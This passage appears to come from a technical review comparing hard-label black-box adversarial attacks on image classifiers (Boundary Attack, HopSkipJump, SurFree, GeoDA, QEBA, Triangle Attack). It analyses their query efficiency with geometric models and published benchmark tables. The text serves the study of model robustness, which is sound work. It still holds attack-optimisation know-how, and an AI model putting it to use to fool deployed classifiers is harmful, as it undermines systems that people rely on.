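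An attack with 1,000 queries took 7.8 seconds per photograph with SurFree, 4.1 with HopSkipJump, and almost ten with GeoDA and QEBA. HopSkipJump could therefore make about 1,900 queries in the time SurFree needs for 1,000. SurFree would still be ahead at distance 10, where its success rate was 57% with 1,000 queries, compared with 40% for HopSkipJump with 2,000.

Averages also hide large differences between photographs. Maho and colleagues show three examples, which they classify by how hard they were for SurFree:

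| L2 distance after 1,000 queries | SurFree | QEBA | GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickadee (easy) | 0.9 | 20.8 | 5.8 |
| King penguin (medium) | 5.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Warthog (difficult) | 13.5 | 13.6 | 18.9 |

SurFree reached a much smaller distance than the other two attacks on the chickadee, but twice their distance on the king penguin. QEBA's image of the chickadee still had the label "stingray" from early in the run. Maho and colleagues observe that QEBA often keeps the label of its random starting image and can settle in a local minimum far from the closest adversarial image.

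### Means beside medians

In Maho and colleagues' tests, SurFree's mean distance on ImageNet after 1,000 queries was 10.22. Chen and colleagues reported a median of 9.75 for HopSkipJump after the same number of queries. SurFree did better in the direct comparison, where it got 57% of photographs within distance 10 and HopSkipJump got only 23%, even though SurFree's mean is slightly higher than the median Chen and colleagues reported for HopSkipJump.

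Part of the problem is the choice between mean and median. Of SurFree's distances, 31% were at most 5 and 57% were at most 10, so the median was between 5 and 10, below the mean.

The experiments also differ. After 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median distance was 9.75 in Chen and colleagues' test, but it must have been between 10 and 30 in Maho and colleagues' test. Even after 2,000 queries, fewer than half of HopSkipJump's distances in Maho and colleagues' test were below 10. Converting every result to a median would not remove differences due to the network, photographs, starting images and software.

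The median distance can be at most twice the mean, because at least half of the distances are no smaller than the median. SurFree's mean after 10,000 queries was 2.72, so its median was at most 5.44. That median could be larger or smaller than HopSkipJump's medians in Chen and colleagues' test, which were 2.30 after 5,000 queries and 0.84 after 20,000.

None of the original papers compares all three attacks. Maho and colleagues left out the Boundary Attack because earlier work had found it less efficient than HopSkipJump, GeoDA and QEBA, and they report no results on CIFAR-10. At 1,000 queries on ImageNet, the Boundary Attack's median distance was almost four times HopSkipJump's, and SurFree did better than HopSkipJump, so it is fairly safe to infer indirectly that SurFree also did better than the Boundary Attack. At 20,000 queries on MNIST, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump were nearly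 equal, but SurFree can't be ranked from these papers because it has no published distance.

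## Why does one attack gain more per query than another?

We can calculate how much closer each query brings an attack to the original image if we assume the decision boundary is a plane. By this reference's own calculation, shown below, HopSkipJump gains the most per query, a Boundary Attack with ideal step sizes gains about half as much, and SurFree gains the least. In measured distances, however, SurFree does not come last, and HopSkipJump improves faster on photographs than the flat-boundary model allows. Restricting the search directions can matter as much as the choice of attack.

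### The value of one direction

Let h be the smallest possible distance from the original image to the boundary, d the distance from the original to the current boundary point, and n the number of values in the image. Let c = h/d. On a flat boundary, c is the cosine of the angle between the boundary's normal and the line from the original to the current boundary point. Because h is fixed, doubling c halves d.

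The normal has a part of length c along this line and a sideways part of length √(1 − c²). SurFree draws a random sideways direction, which on average captures 1/(n − 1) of the squared sideways part. If the attack then finds the best point in the plane exactly, the new value of c² is on average

c² + (1 − c²)/(n − 1).

Far from the minimum, c is small and the rise is about 1/n per direction.

HopSkipJump adds up B random directions after reversing those that lead back to the original label. Their components along the normal, with an average size of √(2/(πn)), add up to B√(2/(πn)), while the sum of the other components has a length of only about √B. The cosine between the estimate and the normal is therefore about √(2B/(πn)) while B is far below n. The best point in the plane that contains the estimate raises c² by about

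2B/(πn).

*QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) confirms the constant by proving that, for very small perturbations perpendicular to each other, the expected cosine is √(B/n) times a factor that approaches √(2/π) in high dimensions. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and 100 labels, the cosine is only 0.02, so the estimate is almost 89 degrees away from the normal.

If we include chance variation in the components, HopSkipJump's average rise is (1 + 2(B − 1)/π)/n. With one label (B = 1) this equals 1/n, the same as when SurFree searches one random direction exactly, and each further label adds 64% of that amount. SurFree needs 6 to 16 queries per direction, whereas HopSkipJump needs one per label plus a binary search for the whole batch.

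The formula also explains why, as Maho and colleagues observed, HopSkipJump's batch size has so little effect on its speed. Ten estimates using 10 labels apiece raise c² by about as much in total as one estimate using 100, apart from the extra binary searches. But the model does not support their next step, reducing the batch to zero, because this step replaces labels with searches that use more queries.

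### The best the Boundary Attack could do

The Boundary Attack's gain depends on its sideways step δ and its inward step ε, both measured relative to the current distance. Take a proposal that starts exactly on the boundary. By the condition derived earlier, it stays adversarial for small c if its component along the best sideways direction is more than a times the typical size of 1/√n, where

a = c√n (ε/δ + δ/2).

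For a given a, the inward step is longest when δ = a/(c√n), which gives ε = a²/(2c²n). A larger a makes the steps longer but more likely to fail. The average gain is ε times the chance of success, and it peaks at a ≈ 1.19, where about 12% of proposals succeed. Each query then reduces the natural logarithm of the distance by about 0.083/(c²n) on average.

This is the most a single proposal can gain from a point on the boundary, but a long run gains more per proposal. An accepted move usually ends slightly inside the adversarial region, which leaves room for the next inward step. On a flat boundary with small steps, this margin settles into an exponential distribution, and both the success rate and the gain double, to 23% and about 0.17/(c²n). Neither figure includes the extra queries the attack uses to check its sideways moves.

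The distance is h/c, so a small rise in c² reduces the logarithm of the distance by half that rise divided by c². This puts all three attacks on one scale:

| Attack on a flat boundary, far from the minimum | Rise in c² | Fall in the logarithm of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, ideal steps, starting on the boundary | 0.17/n per query | 0.08/(c²n) per query |
| Boundary Attack, ideal steps, long run | 0.33/n per query | 0.17/(c²n) per query |
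| HopSkipJump, before overheads | 0.64/n per query | 0.32/(c²n) per query |
| SurFree, exact search | 1/n per direction | 0.5/(c²n) per direction |

On ImageNet, HopSkipJump needs about 7,100 queries to get from ten times the minimum distance to five times, and the Boundary Attack needs about 13,600. SurFree needs about 4,500 directions, which take at least 27,000 queries. On CIFAR-10 all these numbers are 49 times smaller, because the images have 49 times fewer values.

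HopSkipJump's advantage over an ideal Boundary Attack is a factor of two in c², which is a factor of only 1.4 in distance. On ImageNet, however, the Boundary Attack's median distance after 5,000 queries was 14 times HopSkipJump's. In the flat-boundary model, discarding failed proposals cannot explain a gap this wide. The Boundary Attack's step sizes are a likelier cause. At ten times the minimum distance on ImageNet, the ideal values are about 0.031 for δ and 0.00047 for ε, so the usual initial ε of 0.01 is 21 times the ideal value.

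### HopSkipJump falls faster than predicted

The model predicts that HopSkipJump's distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of queries, so twenty times as many queries should reduce it by a factor of about 4.5. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the median distance for untargeted attacks on ImageNet fell from 9.75 at 1,000 queries to 0.84 at 20,000, a factor of 11.6.

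The square-root rule ignores the attack's growing batches and shrinking steps, but we can include them. Let q be the cosine between the estimate and the normal, and let s be the step length divided by the current distance. After the step and an exact search back towards the original, the new value of c is

(c + sq) / √(1 + s² + 2scq).

For the earlier two-dimensional example, with c = 3/5 and both s and q equal to 1, this gives 0.894 and a distance of 3.35, as before. Applying the formula to every update in HopSkipJump's schedule gives these predictions:

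| Untargeted HopSkipJump, 1,000 to 20,000 queries | Predicted reduction factor | Measured reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet | 4.8 | 11.6 |

The model predicts smaller improvements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 because the attack gets close to the minimum there and has little left to gain. The model does well on MNIST but underestimates the improvement by a factor of 1.8 on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on ImageNet.

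In other researchers' runs of HopSkipJump on ImageNet, the perturbation also shrank faster than the model predicts. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *GeoDA*, found that it shrank by a factor of 7.9 between 1,000 and 20,000 queries. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, measured a factor of 8.3 between 1,000 and 10,000 queries, where the model gives about 3.4. The factor varies with the images and the software, but all three measurements are far above the prediction.

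The steep fall may mean that HopSkipJump starts unusually slowly. If we take the converged Boundary Attack's median on ImageNet, about 0.12 after conversion, as the minimum distance, the model predicts distances of about 2.2 after 1,000 queries and 0.45 after 20,000. HopSkipJump's measured medians are 4.4 and 1.9 times these predictions. The ratios are rough because the minimum comes from different photographs, but they suggest that something slows the attack early on and has less effect as the distance shrinks.

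### SurFree does better on MNIST than the model allows

SurFree tries between 62 and 166 directions with 1,000 queries, so the model predicts that its distance on MNIST will be 1.3 to 1.8 times HopSkipJump's. But Maho and colleagues found that SurFree reached smaller distances than HopSkipJump up to about 5,000 queries, even though both attacks searched all pixel directions.

SurFree's overheads, which the range of 1.3 to 1.8 leaves out, make the contradiction worse. At two and a half times the minimum distance on MNIST, the best angle in a random plane is typically about 5 degrees. The smallest angle SurFree tests is initially 10 degrees, so most directions fail until the largest permitted angle has halved, and each failure uses six queries.

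Maho and colleagues also ran both attacks on a different network from the one in Chen and colleagues' tests, and used Foolbox's version of HopSkipJump, which could account for some of SurFree's lead. Maho and colleagues plot SurFree's mean distance on MNIST but give no distances for HopSkipJump, so we can't tell how large SurFree's lead is or whether HopSkipJump was slower than the model predicts.

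### Curvature, clipping and overheads

Curvature could explain HopSkipJump's slow start. Far from the original, the normal at the current boundary point may differ greatly from the normal at the closest point, so even a perfect estimate of the current normal would give a poor direction. Any bias in the estimate also shrinks as the attack approaches the original, because HopSkipJump scales its perturbations with the distance.

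An experiment with GeoDA shows that curvature matters in practice. GeoDA estimates the normal to the boundary, searches along it from the original image, and then makes a new estimate at the boundary point it finds. On a flat boundary the normal is the same everywhere, so the attacker should use all the queries on one estimate. But Rahmati and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the queries, and the single estimate gave the worst result. The best was a series of estimates, each using about 1.4 times as many queries as the one before.

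They also prove that on a boundary with limited curvature, the excess distance eventually shrinks by a constant factor per iteration if the estimates are perfect. They set this factor to 0.6 in their experiments after trying several values on ten images. If a similar factor applied to HopSkipJump, about 8% of the initial excess would remain after the five updates that fit into 1,000 queries, and almost none after the 42 that fit into 20,000. With a starting distance of about 37, the excess at 1,000 queries would be about 3, a substantial share of the measured distance of 9.75. This is only an illustration, because HopSkipJump moves differently and the factor was chosen for another attack.

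Curvature explains SurFree's lead on MNIST less well, since the flat-boundary model predicts HopSkipJump's improvement there fairly accurately. SurFree may lead there because the boundary consists of several pieces. An untargeted attack on a digit can succeed with any of nine wrong labels, each with its own piece of boundary. SurFree's tests at up to 30 degrees may land on a closer piece, while HopSkipJump's tiny perturbations only give information about the piece next to the current image.

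Clipping values to the permitted range also changes the geometry. It never increases the distance to the original, because the original's values are all within that range. But it can change the label or the direction of a step. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are black, so an attack can only brighten them. Clipping should matter less for photographs at the distances HopSkipJump reaches after 1,000 queries, where the typical change is about six brightness levels out of 255.

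HopSkipJump's overheads are too small to explain the ImageNet result. The binary searches and step tests use 16% of the first 1,000 queries, which increases the predicted distance by only about 9%. The step lengths add about another 8%. Failed steps could add more, but Chen and colleagues do not report how often they occur. Neither the HopSkipJump nor the SurFree experiments separate the effects of curvature, clipping and implementation, so the cause of the mismatch is still unknown.

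### What a subspace gains and loses

So far, the attacks have drawn their directions from all n dimensions. Suppose they use only m of them, and that this subspace contains a fraction f of the normal's squared length. An estimate from B labels then has a squared cosine of 2B/(πm) with the part of the normal inside the subspace, and f times that with the whole normal. The rise in c² is therefore

2Bf/(πm),

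which is fn/m times the rise in the full space. The same factor applies to a random direction in SurFree.

A subspace chosen at random gains nothing on average, because it is expected to contain a fraction m/n of the normal's squared length, which makes the factor 1. The attacker needs a subspace that contains a larger fraction. Attackers usually choose low image frequencies, because a network's gradient tends to have similar values at neighbouring pixels.

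The price is a larger final distance. If the perturbation has to stay in the subspace, the closest boundary point the attacker can reach is at distance

h/√f.

The starting image can add one direction from outside the subspace, which normally changes this limit very little.

Li and colleagues found in their experiments that a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions contained half the gradient's length, or a quarter of its squared length. The gain per label is then 16 × 1/4 = 4 times as large, but the distance cannot fall below twice the minimum. With 100 labels, the expected cosine rises from 0.02 to 0.04. Li and colleagues state about 0.06, but their formula gives 0.04.

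For these values, the model predicts that the full space overtakes the subspace only after about 68,000 queries. An attacker with 1,000 or even 20,000 queries should accept the subspace's higher limit. Someone who wants the smallest possible distance and has hundreds of thousands of queries should search the full space, or at least switch to it later in the run.

Rahmati and colleagues tested the same attack with and without a subspace, using 350 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50. They built the subspace from the low frequencies of the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which expresses an image as a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies.

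| GeoDA, median L2 distance | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full space | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 |
| Low-frequency subspace | 8.16 | 2.51 | 1.01 |
| Reduction | 31% | 25% | 5% |

The advantage shrinks with more queries, as the model predicts. It shrinks sooner than in the example with 68,000 queries, which could mean this subspace contains a smaller fraction of the normal. GeoDA also discards its earlier estimates, so the two cases aren't fully comparable.

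### How much of SurFree's speed comes from its frequencies?

Maho and colleagues ran SurFree on ImageNet with several sets of directions. Some used a DCT of the whole image and others a DCT of each block of 8 by 8 pixels, as in JPEG compression. The table gives the mean L2 distances:

| Directions drawn from | Share of frequencies kept | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels | – | 27.23 | 17.20 |
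| DCT of the whole image | 50% | 26.50 | 15.35 |
| DCT of the whole image | 25% | 32.08 | 21.23 |
| DCT of 8 by 8 blocks | 50% | 19.49 | 10.69 |
| DCT of 8 by 8 blocks | 25% | 18.26 | 9.93 |
| DCT of 8 by 8 blocks, tanh shaping | 50% | 17.38 | 10.22 |
| DCT of 8 by 8 blocks, tanh shaping | 25% | 18.20 | 10.61 |

In the shaped versions, SurFree multiplies each random coefficient by the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) of the size of that coefficient in the original image. The perturbation is then strongest at frequencies the image already contains, where people notice it less. Maho and colleagues chose this shaping with half of the frequencies, which gave the smallest distance after 100 queries. After 1,000 queries, using a quarter of the block frequencies without shaping gave a slightly smaller distance. Shaping in direct proportion to the coefficients was worse than no shaping, with a distance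 of 11.96 after 1,000 queries using half of the frequencies.

Drawing SurFree's search directions from a block transform of the image, instead of from its pixels, reduced the L2 distance at 1,000 queries by 41%. Drawing them from half of the frequencies of the whole image reduced it by only 11%.

HopSkipJump searched all pixels on ImageNet, so SurFree's published lead over it there doesn't show how much SurFree gains by skipping the gradient estimate. The comparison with QEBA and GeoDA is fairer, since both used low frequencies of the whole image. When SurFree also used the whole-image transform, it stayed ahead only up to about 800 queries.

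The subspace formula cannot explain all of these numbers. Keeping half of the dimensions can at most double the gain per direction, because f cannot exceed 1. The distance should therefore stay at or above 17.20/√2 = 12.2, but it fell to 10.69 with half of the block frequencies. A possible explanation is that SurFree abandons directions whose best angle is small, so a moderate increase in the typical angle can make many directions succeed that would otherwise fail.

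Searching a quarter of the whole-image frequencies worked worse than using all pixels, which is also puzzling. By the formula, this quarter must contain less than a quarter of the squared normal. Yet Li and colleagues found a quarter of it in a sixteenth of the dimensions, and both groups attacked a ResNet-18. Differences in how they measured the gradient or selected the frequencies could explain the discrepancy, but neither paper settles this.

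### Better directions without another model

The assumption that low-frequency directions are promising is an example of a prior, an assumption the attack makes about directions before it has made any queries. Several attacks add such priors to the methods above, and some of these need only the target's labels.

QEBA follows HopSkipJump's procedure but draws the perturbations from a subspace. One version, QEBA-S, creates random noise on a 56-by-56 grid and enlarges it smoothly to 224 by 224. Another, QEBA-F, draws random low frequencies and converts them to pixels. Li and colleagues tested them in targeted attacks on 50 pairs of ImageNet photographs. With 5,000 queries, QEBA-F got 42% of the images within an L2 distance of about 12, QEBA-S got 40%, and HopSkipJump got 16%.

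At 20,000 queries, QEBA-F still led HopSkipJump by 66% to 28% at a distance of about 3.9. This is consistent with the subspace calculation, since the budget is far below 68,000. With only 50 pairs, each one counts for two percentage points, so the differences between QEBA's versions are weak evidence that one is better than another.

GeoDA builds its prior into the covariance matrix, which determines how much noise it adds in each direction. Setting the variance outside the low-frequency subspace to zero keeps every perturbation inside it and lowers the median L2 perturbation at 1,000 queries from 11.76 to 8.16 (see the table above).

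The Biased Boundary Attack, introduced in *Guessing Smart* (2018), keeps the Boundary Attack's random walk but uses two priors to shape the noise. The first is Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern from computer graphics that consists mainly of low frequencies. The second is a mask that concentrates the noise where the current image still differs from the original. According to *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019), the attack multiplies each noise value by the matching mask value, then rescales the result to length 1.

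The developers entered a version without the mask in a 2018 competition that allowed each targeted attack 1,000 queries per 64-by-64-pixel image. Perlin noise alone reduced the median L2 distance from 20.2 to 15.1. Perlin noise also helped the most in the main ImageNet experiments of *Guessing Smart*, followed by the mask.

The mask's benefit depends heavily on the starting picture. If its background resembles the original's, the mask can leave those pixels almost untouched and concentrate the changes on the object. In one published example, the distance after 15,000 iterations was 13.19 with the mask and 27.10 without it. In another, the mask alone made no noticeable difference (42.69 with it, 42.36 without), but combining it with Perlin noise reduced the distance to 12.37.

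### Directions borrowed from a substitute model

Other priors require a substitute, a second network whose gradients the attacker can compute. The Biased Boundary Attack can mix such a gradient into its noise as a third prior. *Guessing Smart* attributes this prior's effect, the smallest of the three in its ImageNet experiments, to a weak substitute. In the competition, with stronger substitutes, the prior reduced the median from 15.1 to 9.5. With all three priors, the attack reached an 85% success rate on ImageNet after 15,000 queries.

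GeoDA has a similar option, which shifts its perturbations towards the normal of another network's boundary. QEBA-I, a third version of QEBA, also needs other networks. Li and colleagues computed gradients for 280,000 images, averaged them over five networks, and kept the 9,408 directions that best described them. QEBA-I got 36% of the images within a distance of about 12 after 5,000 queries, which was no better than using plain low frequencies. Li and colleagues suspect that 280,000 gradients were too few for a space with 150,528 dimensions.

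Output-diversified sampling, by Tashiro and colleagues, instead gives each class a random weight between −1 and 1 and uses the gradient of the weighted sum of the substitute's class scores as the search direction. Moving in this direction changes the substitute's outputs a lot, and ideally the target's too. At each step, the attacker draws new weights and picks a substitute at random.

The subspace calculation may explain why this can work so well. For a given image, the directions from one substitute are all combinations of at most 1,000 class gradients, so they span less than 1% of the 150,528 dimensions. If the target's normal lies largely in this subspace, the factor fn/m is large.

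Tashiro and colleagues added these directions to the ordinary Boundary Attack and tested it on 300 ImageNet photographs, with a ResNet-50 as the target and four other networks as substitutes. After 10,000 queries, the median L2 distance was 0.57, compared with 4.30 without these directions. HopSkipJump reached 1.79 in the same test without a substitute. Good directions therefore made the Boundary Attack more query-efficient than HopSkipJump, although it used information from the substitutes that HopSkipJump did not have.

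Access to suitable substitutes is a strong assumption, because an attacker who sees only labels may not know what data the target was trained on. Tashiro and colleagues therefore trained five weaker substitutes on 100 ImageNet classes that did not occur among the attacked images. The median perturbation after 10,000 queries rose to 0.98, still less than a quarter of the ordinary Boundary Attack's. Networks with random weights did not produce the varied outputs the method needs.

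## Do later comparisons confirm the ranking?

Later comparisons confirm Chen and colleagues' finding that HopSkipJump needs far fewer queries than the Boundary Attack. They confirm SurFree's lead over HopSkipJump only for small query budgets. On ImageNet, SurFree is ahead after 2,000 queries, but HopSkipJump usually has the smaller mean distance after 10,000. The strongest newer attacks reduce that distance to about a third, largely because they search a subspace.

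*Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (Ma, Guo et al., 2021) compares the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump on the same networks. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu et al., 2025) does the same for HopSkipJump and SurFree, and *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng et al., 2025) adds several newer attacks. All three papers report mean L2 distances over 1,000 images. They share an author, Chen Ma, and each introduces its own attack, which looks better if the older attacks perform badly. None compares the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and SurFree together, and none uses MNIST.

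### The Boundary Attack against HopSkipJump

Ma, Guo and colleagues attacked four networks on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet (299 by 299 pixels), using only correctly classified images. They translated the original HopSkipJump program into PyTorch and gave it the same settings as their own attack. Because their attack also uses HopSkipJump's direction estimate, poor settings would have hurt their own results too.

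The table gives the mean L2 distances for untargeted attacks, with the Boundary Attack's distance first in each pair and HopSkipJump's second:

| Network | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet-272 | 5.64 / 1.28 | 4.41 / 0.33 | 1.70 / 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, GDAS | 2.72 / 0.76 | 2.37 / 0.26 | 1.11 / 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28 | 4.43 / 0.80 | 3.44 / 0.30 | 0.83 / 0.23 |
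| CIFAR-10, WRN-40 | 4.38 / 0.78 | 3.37 / 0.29 | 0.82 / 0.23 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 107.6 / 57.3 | 95.8 / 15.5 | 60.3 / 8.0 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 116.1 / 63.7 | 104.5 / 17.9 | 66.3 / 8.9 |
| ImageNet, SENet-154 | 76.0 / 38.0 | 67.0 / 10.2 | 40.7 / 4.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 64.0 / 27.4 | 56.5 / 7.6 | 31.4 / 4.0 |

HopSkipJump has the smaller mean in every row and at every budget, and also in all the targeted tests. On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack's mean after 5,000 queries is 9 to 13 times HopSkipJump's. Chen and colleagues found ratios of 11 and 12 between the medians in their untargeted tests, so the two papers agree well even though they use different networks and statistics.

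On ImageNet, the ratio is about 2 after 1,000 queries and between 7 and 8.5 after 10,000. In the targeted tests, where both attacks started from a picture of the target class, the ratio is only 2.4 to 3.1 after 10,000 queries.

The Boundary Attack again starts slowly. On Inception-v3, its mean untargeted perturbation fell by 6% between 2,000 and 5,000 queries, then by 37% between 5,000 and 10,000. We would expect this pattern if the initial step sizes were too large, so the gap probably reflects the attack's default settings as well as its method. A comparison that ends at 10,000 queries, just as the attack is speeding up, cannot show whether the attack eventually catches up, as it did on MNIST after 20,000 queries.

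### HopSkipJump against SurFree

Ma, Xu and colleagues compared HopSkipJump and SurFree on eight ImageNet networks. Five are convolutional networks like those in the original papers, and three are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. They adapted SurFree's official code and kept its usual settings, including the restriction to half of the image frequencies. HopSkipJump searched all pixel directions with an initial batch of 100.

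The table shows the results of untargeted attacks after 10,000 queries. The success rate is the share of images for which the attack found an adversarial example within an L2 distance of 16.4 for the two Inception networks, which take larger images, and 12.3 for the others.

| Network | Mean, HopSkipJump | Mean, SurFree | Success, HopSkipJump | Success, SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (transformer) | 5.64 | 6.30 | 96.7% | 91.6% |
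| GC ViT (transformer) | 7.96 | 10.97 | 82.8% | 65.4% |
| Swin (transformer) | 10.64 | 13.06 | 70.3% | 58.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 5.16 | 6.63 | 95.8% | 88.1% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.48 | 7.55 | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| SENet-154 | 9.39 | 8.25 | 74.9% | 79.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 12.01 | 11.65 | 81.1% | 79.1% |
| Inception-v4 | 11.65 | 13.82 | 82.1% | 69.7% |

After 10,000 queries, HopSkipJump has the smaller mean perturbation on six of the eight networks, including all three transformers, where SurFree's mean is 12% to 38% larger. The order therefore does not depend on whether the network is convolutional. Perturbation sizes vary at least as much within each type of network as between types. HopSkipJump needs about the same perturbation for ViT as for ResNet-101, but almost twice as much for Swin as for ViT.

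On Inception-v3, SurFree has the smaller mean distance, but HopSkipJump gets more images below the threshold. This can happen when a few very large distances raise HopSkipJump's mean.

The order changes with fewer queries. On Inception-v4, SurFree's mean after 2,000 queries was 38.5, compared with 44.5 for HopSkipJump. Both means were about 26 after 4,000 queries, and HopSkipJump's was lower from 6,000 on. On Swin, SurFree's mean was still lower after 4,000 queries, at 23.6 compared with 27.3, but slightly higher after 6,000. On ViT, SurFree's mean was only slightly lower after 2,000 queries, at 19.0 compared with 19.4.

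Ma, Xu and colleagues also report the area under the curve of mean distance against queries, which is smaller when an attack stays closer to the original image throughout the run. SurFree has the smaller area on Swin, SENet-154 and both Inception networks, and HopSkipJump has the smaller area on the other four, so neither attack is clearly better over the whole range up to 10,000 queries.

SurFree's early lead in the newer test agrees with the results of Maho and colleagues. After 10,000 queries, however, HopSkipJump led in the newer test, while SurFree led in theirs, which used another network and a smaller initial batch for HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump's later lead fits the flat-boundary model, in which it gains more per query. It took that lead even without the help of a subspace.

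A smaller experiment is relevant to SurFree's decision not to estimate gradients. Ma, Guo and colleagues varied the initial batch size of their own attack in targeted tests on a ResNet-50. Smaller batches generally gave better results, but a batch of 5 did worse than a batch of 30. Maho and colleagues were therefore right that large first batches waste queries, but shrinking them stopped helping before the batch size reached zero.

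### Targeted attacks, CIFAR-10 and the missing pair

Ma, Xu and colleagues also tested the targeted version of SurFree, which Maho and colleagues had left untested, with the same starting image for every attack:

| Mean L2 distance, targeted | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, HopSkipJump | 79.0 | 33.0 | 19.5 |
| Inception-v4, SurFree | 74.9 | 39.0 | 23.2 |
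| ViT, HopSkipJump | 44.9 | 14.2 | 8.9 |
| ViT, SurFree | 53.1 | 16.9 | 9.2 |
| Swin, HopSkipJump | 51.0 | 21.7 | 12.8 |
| Swin, SurFree | 61.3 | 29.7 | 18.7 |

SurFree is ahead only on Inception-v4 after 2,000 queries. On the two transformers, HopSkipJump leads at every budget in the table. SurFree works despite the strong curvature of targeted boundaries, and on ViT it is only 3% behind HopSkipJump after 20,000 queries.

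Ma, Xu and colleagues publish their CIFAR-10 results only as curves, so their paper gives no exact distance for SurFree on this dataset, which Maho and colleagues left out.

The Boundary Attack and SurFree can be compared only indirectly. On Inception-v4, the Boundary Attack's mean perturbation was 66.3 after 10,000 queries in the 2021 paper, while SurFree's was 38.5 after 2,000 queries in the 2025 paper. Both papers used 1,000 images of the same size, and the choice of images is unlikely to explain such a large gap. SurFree therefore almost certainly finds smaller perturbations on ImageNet at these query budgets.

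The 2025 papers include the Biased Boundary Attack only with its substitute-gradient prior, so its results do not show how the original Boundary Attack would perform. On Inception-v4, its mean perturbation was smaller than those of HopSkipJump and SurFree after 2,000 queries (28.4) but larger than both after 10,000 (14.2).

It is also unclear whether HopSkipJump or SurFree finds smaller perturbations on more recent kinds of model. Both 2025 papers attack CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts, but their CLIP tables include neither attack. Sign-OPT, a successor to Opt, ended with a mean perturbation of 35.7 on CLIP after 10,000 queries, compared with 4.6 on ViT. The CLIP test used different images, but the difference is large enough that results on ImageNet classifiers are a poor guide to results on CLIP.

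### How strong was the HopSkipJump baseline?

Four ImageNet networks appear in both the 2021 and the 2025 comparison, and HopSkipJump did much worse in the later one. Sign-OPT, which both papers also tested, did slightly better:

| Mean L2 distance, untargeted, 10,000 queries | HopSkipJump, 2021 | HopSkipJump, 2025 | Sign-OPT, 2021 | Sign-OPT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 7.97 | 12.01 | 8.68 | 8.13 |
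| Inception-v4 | 8.91 | 11.65 | 9.26 | 8.79 |
| SENet-154 | 4.84 | 9.39 | 5.25 | 5.11 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.02 | 5.16 | 6.05 | 4.75 |

HopSkipJump beats Sign-OPT on all four networks in the 2021 paper but loses to it on all four in the 2025 paper, which introduces an improved form of Sign-OPT. Harder images cannot explain the reversal, because they would have increased Sign-OPT's distances too.

An important difference between the settings is the value of γ, a parameter in HopSkipJump's program that multiplies the threshold of the binary search. Ma, Guo and colleagues set it to 1,000 on ImageNet, while Ma, Xu and colleagues list a value of 1, which matches the formula in Chen and colleagues' paper. In programs that follow the original code, the test perturbations grow with this threshold, so they were probably a thousand times smaller in the 2025 tests.

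At distance 12 from a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, a perturbation of the smaller size changes a typical pixel value by only about one and a half times the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1, so rounding would distort many of the random directions. The stricter threshold also adds about ten queries to each binary search, but over a whole run this is less than 3% of the query budget.

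If rounding is the cause, its effect should grow as the attack gets closer to the original image. On Inception-v4, HopSkipJump's mean distance in the untargeted test was 5% larger in the 2025 paper than in the 2021 paper after 2,000 queries, and 31% larger after 10,000. In the targeted test, where the distance was still above 30 after 10,000 queries, the difference was only 6%.

Rounding doesn't explain the result on SENet-154, where the mean nearly doubled even though the distances were larger than on ResNet-101. The 2025 paper also tested the Generalized Tangent Attack, which uses the same direction estimate as HopSkipJump. On SENet-154, the Generalized Tangent Attack reached 5.43, compared with 9.39 for HopSkipJump. On the other seven networks, the two attacks were within about 10% of each other. HopSkipJump's result on SENet-154 therefore looks like an outlier.

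This affects the comparison with SurFree, because SENet-154 and Inception-v3 are the only networks where SurFree had the smaller mean distance after 10,000 queries. HopSkipJump's 2021 distances on both are far below SurFree's. With better settings, HopSkipJump might have had the smaller mean distance on all eight networks, but only a new run on the same images could confirm this.

SurFree's early lead is better supported. Even the 2021 value for HopSkipJump on Inception-v4 after 2,000 queries, 42.3, is higher than SurFree's 38.5. But HopSkipJump would probably have caught up before 4,000 queries.

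### Small changes to the geometry

The Tangent Attack, by Ma, Guo and colleagues, changes only HopSkipJump's step. It places an imaginary hemisphere on the adversarial side of the boundary point and jumps to the point where a line from the original input is tangent to the hemisphere, whereas HopSkipJump moves along the estimated normal. If the boundary is flat, the tangent line crosses the boundary closer to the original than a line to any other point on the hemisphere would.

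The jump needs no extra queries, but it helps mainly in targeted attacks. After 10,000 queries on ImageNet, it reduced HopSkipJump's mean perturbation by 9% to 16% in targeted tests and changed it by about 2% or less in untargeted ones.

Ma, Guo and colleagues suggest that the boundary is smoother near the narrow region of a target class, but measurements by Reza and colleagues and by Sun show strong curvature there. A simpler possibility is that a better step matters more when the attack is still far from the original.

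Like SurFree, *Triangle Attack* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does not estimate the gradient. It picks a random line through the original image. This line and the current adversarial image define a plane. In that plane, the attack builds triangles with the original and current images as two corners, and adjusts the angles until the third corner is adversarial.

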